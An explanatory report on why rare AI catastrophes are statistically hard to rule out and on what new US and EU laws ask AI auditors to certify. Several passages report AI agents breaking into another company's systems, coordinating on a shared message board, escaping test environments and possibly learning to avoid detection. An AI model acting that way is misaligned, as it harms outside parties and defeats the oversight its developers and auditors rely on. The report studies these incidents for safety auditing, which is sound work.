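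The rule also works for periods of time. If four developers each operate for three years without a catastrophe, their 12 developer-years give an upper limit of 3/12, or 0.25 catastrophes per developer per year. To show that the rate is below 1 percent a year, they would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take the four developers 75 years.

The 25 percent a year is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The record is consistent with developers being very good or quite dangerous. If the true rate were 10 percent a year, 12 developer-years would still pass without a catastrophe about 30 percent of the time.

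Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to show that an aircraft's software met the standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing and gives it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. The program therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch it run for a billion hours without one.

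Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because testers first find the faults that cause errors most often, and each further improvement then takes proportionally more testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, also acknowledges that such high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

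### Test miles for driverless cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe, using American drivers' 2013 record for comparison.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show they are 20 percent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
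| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column also comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. It would take about 500 years to show that they cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. If they caused no injuries, it would take only about two months to show that they cause no more injuries than human drivers. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but this proved very little because human drivers cause only about one death per 92 million miles.

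Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic. The standard of comparison, the death rate for American drivers, changes during a long test (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Safer cars also take longer to evaluate. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend adding simulations and other tests, running pilot projects, and writing regulations that officials can revise as evidence arrives.

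### Two reviewers with the same record

Because the record contains so little data, a reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini express such beliefs as a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of catastrophe is. A shape a and a period b define the curve, and its mean is a/b. After x catastrophes in t years, the mean becomes (a + x)/(b + t). With a shape of 1, a reviewer reasons roughly as if she had already seen one catastrophe in b years.

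In an invented example, two reviewers examine the same 12 clean developer-years, and both start with a shape of 1. One initially expects a rate of 1 percent a year, so her b is 100. The other expects 20 percent, so his b is 5.

| | Expected rate beforehand | After 12 clean years | After 12 years with one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 1/100 = 1% | 1/112 = 0.9% | 2/112 = 1.8% |
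| Second reviewer | 1/5 = 20% | 1/17 = 5.9% | 2/17 = 11.8% |

Both reviewers have reasoned correctly, but after 12 clean years their estimates still differ by a factor of more than six. The estimates would come within a factor of two only after 90 clean years. The first reviewer's 0.9 percent depends almost entirely on her starting assumption, so a board that receives this figure should ask where that assumption came from.

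In a starker example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50 percent chance of running for a million more. In one case they work through, the observer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46 percent chance of running that long, so the test barely changed the estimate.

### Ranking causes and measuring improvement

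A developer may have enough incidents to count but too few to tell which causes are more common. Suppose a developer had 12 incidents last year because of misconfigured test environments and 8 because of stolen passwords. If the two causes were equally common, each of the 20 incidents would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (p = 0.50). The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even with 100 incidents, a split in the same proportions, 60 to 40, would be borderline.

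The order also depends on how staff define the categories. If they divide the 12 misconfigurations into 7 network errors and 5 permission errors, stolen passwords become the most common cause. An auditor should therefore treat causes with similar counts as tied and focus more on how much harm each could do.

It is just as hard to show that a new safeguard has reduced incidents. If the developer has 4 incidents a year and hopes to halve them, the number of years of data it needs on each side of the change is about

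T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 2) / (4 − 2)² ≈ 12.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real halving. A fall from 4 incidents one year to 2 the next is very weak evidence that a developer's incident rate has dropped, because six incidents would split at least that unevenly 69 percent of the time if the rate were the same in both years.

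Combining developers' records makes a change in incident rates much easier to detect. If ten similar developers introduced the same safeguard at the same time, and their total fell from 40 incidents a year to 20, about 14 months of data from before the safeguard and another 14 from after would be enough to detect the fall. But this calculation assumes that the developers are comparable, that their incidents are independent and that nothing else has changed, which is rarely true in AI.

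### Why AI makes the problem worse

A developer may replace its models several times a year, so a clean record describes systems it no longer runs. Suppose growing capabilities double the risk every year in the earlier example of four developers with three clean years each. The early years then count for less, and the upper limit for the latest year rises from 0.25 to 0.43 catastrophes per developer. For the following year it is 0.86. Repairs are a problem too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time.

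Failures of AI systems are also correlated. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used one message board in July were not 1,200 independent trials. As a rough illustration, 1,000 runs without a failure, in ten groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within each group, provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 92, independent runs. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3.3 percent per run instead of 0.3 percent.

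Different developers' models may also fail together. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, this helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. AI developers use similar training methods and test their models on similar tasks, so four developers probably provide less than four times as much evidence as one.

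Finally, some incidents go unnoticed or unreported. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but the break-ins by Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for months. If developers notice and report only half of their serious incidents, 12 years without a reported incident provide only as much evidence as six years with full reporting, and the upper limit on the incident rate doubles to 0.5 a year.

### Near misses and precursor analysis

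Near misses are more common than disasters, so an auditor can learn from them sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied them since 1979 using a formal method called precursor analysis. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If this chance is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor. Adding up the chances for all precursors gives a rough estimate of how many accidents the industry should have expected, even if it had none.

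An AI developer could do the same. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has improved its monitoring and now records an agent leaving its test environment 30 times a year. In trials with planted failures, staff stop 90 percent of such escapes in time. The engineers guess that 2 percent of the rest would end in a serious incident. The expected number of serious incidents is then 30 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.06 a year, about one every 17 years.

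Larkfield can observe the first two numbers but has to guess the third. If the third is 20 percent instead of 2, Larkfield should expect 0.6 serious incidents a year. Precursor analysis shows which step the uncertainty comes from, so Larkfield can work on that step, but it does not remove the uncertainty. The method also lets the company detect changes sooner. Detecting a fall in escapes from 30 a year to 15 would take about 19 months of data before and after the change, compared with 12 years for a fall from 4 incidents a year to 2.

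Near misses predict disasters when both begin the same way and only luck or a weak final barrier separates them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half the reactor's core. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on a shared server in May and June 2026 were near misses of this kind, because the agents used a similar message board to organize the July breach.

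Near misses are a poor guide to disasters with different causes. On April 20, 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening the well blew out and 11 men died. The low rate of falls and crushed fingers was not evidence about the pressure in the well. Likewise, a drop in rude or inaccurate chatbot replies is weak evidence about whether agents will break into another company's systems.

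Larkfield's estimate also assumes that a fixed share of escapes leads to harm, but a more capable agent might escape less often and do more damage each time. The number of recorded near misses could fall because training had taught the model to avoid detection.

What prevented harm in each near miss also matters. A near miss is partly reassuring if a safeguard worked as designed, because it counts as a successful test of that safeguard, but not if harm was avoided by chance, such as when a password happened to have expired. Logging both cases only as "no harm done" leaves out the most useful information about them.

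### Incident databases and reporting schemes

A single AI developer sees few near misses, so it needs to learn from those of other developers. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

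The American aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff report their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Much of the scheme's success probably comes from sending the reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone.

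There are several public collections of AI incidents, but most depend on information that was already public. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies mainly on news reports, so it cannot include a near miss that only a company's engineers know about. METR's catalogue of agent incidents is a partial exception because it includes some private cases.

A better scheme for AI would record the model and version, how many runs or hours of use the report covers, what stopped the incident, and whether staff found it through monitoring or by accident. It would accept reports from individual employees as well as companies. At Larkfield, managers had filed three near misses as software bugs, and an engineer who disagreed would have had nowhere to send a report. Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents do not apply to events below the legal threshold, which are the most useful for prevention.

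Under any reporting scheme, the most honest developer may look the most dangerous. Confidentiality reduces this problem but makes the reports harder for outsiders to check. NASA's practice of publishing accounts without names is a reasonable compromise, but there are so few leading AI developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. They are better for discovering new ways an incident could happen, which developers can then test for.

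### Expert estimates and their limits

For some steps, the only number is an expert's guess. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA staff put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. By the end of the program, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

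One way to improve such estimates is to ask the experts other questions whose answers will soon be known, and to give more weight to the experts who answer them well. Deployment simulation could supply the questions. Before a release, each expert would forecast how often the new model will lie about its tools or claim work it has not done, and the results would be known within weeks. But an expert who forecasts common failures well may still be bad at forecasting catastrophes, and no score can test that ability directly.

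Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating calculated risks cautiously by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the calculation is false. If a developer calculates a catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 1 percent chance that its threat model omits an important path, a cautious reviewer would put the risk at about 1 percent, however precise the original calculation was.

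They also describe a way to depend less on such numbers. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed, however good the evidence looked. A plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate safety mechanism. An auditor could apply a similar cap to AI developers. If a developer cannot show that its agents will misuse a database password less than once in 10,000 runs, and a single misuse would be a disaster, it should not give them the password.

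## What the new laws ask auditors to certify

A law that makes audits compulsory can require the auditor to certify that the developer followed its own safety framework, or that it adequately controls the risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires something close to the first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would require the first for large developers and both for the very largest. California's law on auditors does not require anyone to hire one, and the European Union leaves the judgment about risk mainly to the developer.

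| Text | Status | What an outsider must assess |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | "compliance with the requirements of this Section" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The model's abilities and safeguards, while the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| California SB 813 | Law, but audits are optional | "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law |
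| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | "compliance with the frontier AI framework of such developer" |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Adequacy "for achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |

### Illinois

From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

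The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had promised to monitor all its internal agents, the auditor would find that the tool missed the overnight runs and report a deviation. But if Larkfield had promised only to review internal use every quarter, and did so, it would comply even though it could stop only 3 of 20 bad actions.

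Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers. The violations listed by the Illinois General Assembly include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, so a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less.

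An Illinois auditor who wants to examine the risk itself could rely on one provision of the section she audits. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. She could argue that she needs to see the evidence behind any claim that the risk is low, including the wording of a staff survey like Anthropic's. But nothing clearly requires auditors to read the law this broadly, and a developer may prefer to hire one who doesn't.

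### The European Union and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models set their own criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether each model meets them, and promise not to proceed with a model that doesn't. Outside evaluators normally test the model too, but a developer can skip this step if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators do not certify the developer's conclusion. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's reports and can challenge them, somewhat as HSE's assessors challenged safety cases, but the developer does not need its approval to release a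 model.

California nearly adopted an outcome standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, under which a new state commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that achieve "demonstrable outcomes", and IVOs would have verified that a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the final text, which became law on September 9 without the commission or the standard. Under the law, an IVO is an auditor whom a state agency designates as expert in assessing AI risk. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs.

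The law's effect in court shrank as well. Early versions gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits, and later versions gave them a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. In the final version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. AB 1405, a companion law signed the same day, was meant to create a registry of independent AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California may therefore have qualified auditors by 2028 without requiring any developer to use them.

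The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker than any of the binding laws because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

### What counts as a serious incident

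Three of the American texts build on the same idea of catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They also require developers to report some less serious events.

| Text | Events the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; some deception by a model against its developer | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
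| California's 2025 frontier AI law | The same events | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | The same events, but theft, tampering and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 if the risk is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm |

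The Hugging Face breach shows how the wording of these laws can affect whether an incident must be reported. Nobody was hurt, so under Illinois law OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it counted as deception. That category excludes behavior in a test designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was designed to elicit an attack on an outside company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that phrase.

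In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 19 or 20, so its report would have been due about ten days after the attack ended. A developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report, and one that never notices an incident has no deadline. An auditor should therefore measure how long the developer took to discover each incident, as well as how long it then took to report it.

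### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The bill would require a large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, to hire an auditor every year to check that it complied with its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate. A developer that passed the first audit but failed the second would probably have a weak framework.

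Unlike in Illinois, the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write them, along with the rules for licensing IVOs. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its metrics and methods.

The bill's adequacy standard defines acceptable mitigation as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $300 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $500 billion a year and the model fails. The threshold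 is 3 percent, but nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 percent from 5 percent.

This requirement is weaker than the British rule for oil platforms. Suppose a safeguard costing $10 million would halve the 1 percent risk. The British rule would require it, because the cost is tiny compared with the $50 billion in expected losses it would prevent. Under the bill's definition, the model would be acceptable without it. A more useful model could also be acceptable at a higher risk, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The Under Secretary's regulations could narrow the definition, for example by requiring IVOs to recommend any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

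### What an IVO could see and do

An IVO could demand "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work, whereas OpenAI's current assessors have only the access the company agreed to. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access.

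The IVO would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether those fixes were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy, and officials could challenge the redactions. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

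A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a developer that barely qualifies as very large. The fines are for failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing access or not responding to a report. They do not clearly cover leaving a recommended fix undone, although regulations could require corrective action.

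The government's main power over the risk itself would be an emergency order to suspend or restrict work on a model or its use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with possible renewal. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary could issue an order only if the catastrophic risk was present or impending. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

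### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said on September 17 that he hoped for a hearing in November. He thought Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a floor vote in December.

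If the bill passes, it will probably displace the state laws on auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The first Illinois audits might then never take place. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. However, the adequacy standard is one of the bill's less clear rules.

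### The case for judging results

Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. The organization wants one public standard and a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licenses of those whose work failed in practice. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had also warned in June that government standards would quickly become outdated.

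An outcome standard also removes the incentive for developers to make their commitments vague. When regulators fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious legal department will replace "we will" with "we may", as xAI did in several commitments. A developer gains nothing from vaguer promises if the auditor asks whether the risk is under control. Minimum requirements for frameworks would also reduce this problem, but officials would have to keep rewriting the requirements.

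### Four objections to licensed verifiers

The most obvious objection is that the standard is vague. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they estimated its benefits differently, and a developer could not know in advance what it had to do to pass. One reply is that the standard would become more specific as the government approved each IVO's plan. Anthropic has proposed a more modest task for outside evaluators. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would review the developer's risk report and say publicly whether they disagreed with its main claims, including the overall level of risk. This kind of review doesn't require evaluators to certify that anything is safe, and METR has already shown that it can be done.

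Verifiers may also compete to be lenient, since the developer would choose its own IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of mortgage securities and gave their highest ratings to securities that later collapsed. The bill offers some protection against this. Developers could not keep an unfavorable report from the government, the government could order another assessment to check the findings, and regulations would cover conflicts of interest. Public or pooled funding, which Anthropic also suggests exploring, would address the incentive more directly.

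Expertise is also scarce. Four California business associations told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or enough resources for complex audits. METR's study of one question at one company took four researchers about 11 weeks, and an IVO would have to cover a whole company twice a year. Supporters can answer that laws create demand and that the bill gives firms time to form, since very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for clients. IVOs could also subcontract work to specialists. These are fair points about the adequacy assessment, but the yearly compliance audits would begin one year after the bill became law, whether or not good auditors existed.

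The last objection is that the public may trust an IVO as independent because the government licensed it, even though the companies it audits pay it. The bill would also shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, and a small firm could not pay for $1 billion in damage anyway. But victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless, so the threat of losing its license would have to deter carelessness.

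### Judging verifiers when incidents are rare

Losing the license is a credible threat only if the government can tell a careful IVO from a lax one. Suppose there are five IVOs, each with two developers as clients. Four are careful, and each of their clients has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe per year. The fifth is lax, and each of its clients has a 5 percent chance. After five years, the lax IVO has a 60 percent chance of a clean record, and there is a 33 percent chance that at least one careful IVO has had a catastrophe among its clients. A government that revoked licenses after catastrophes would punish a careful IVO almost as often as it caught the lax one.

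Such a rule would not deter leniency either. If a lenient opinion keeps a contract worth $10 million a year in profit, and losing the license would cost the IVO $50 million, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of losing the license is below 20 percent a year. The lax IVO in the example has only about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in any year.

Less serious incidents are more common, and the government would receive reports of some that hurt nobody under the FRONTIER Act. But judging an IVO by how many its clients have would penalize it for making them search their logs properly. A fairer measure is the share of each client's incidents whose causes the IVO had warned about.

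The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified "fail to achieve" acceptable mitigation. A model can fail this standard without harming anyone, so the bill does not require the government to wait for an incident. But someone has to establish the failure, and the case for IVOs is based on the government's limited understanding of these systems. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, though they would draw on the same small supply of experts.

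The power to order repeat assessments is more promising. The government could have testers plant 40 weaknesses in a copy of a developer's system and ask two IVOs to look for them. If one found 32 and the other 18, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and the government would know within weeks rather than decades. Repeat assessments would also discourage leniency. If an IVO had a one in four chance of being rechecked each year, and rechecks exposed leniency nine times out of ten, a lenient IVO would have a 22.5 percent chance each year of losing its license, enough to make leniency unprofitable in the example. Like any test that uses planted failures, though, this one would cover only known kinds of failure.

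An IVO would keep its license after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This rewards candor, but it also encourages an IVO to protect itself by listing 200 possible weaknesses in every report, so that any later failure is already on the list. The government could require each IVO to rank the weaknesses it reports and, after an incident, check how high the IVO had ranked the actual cause.
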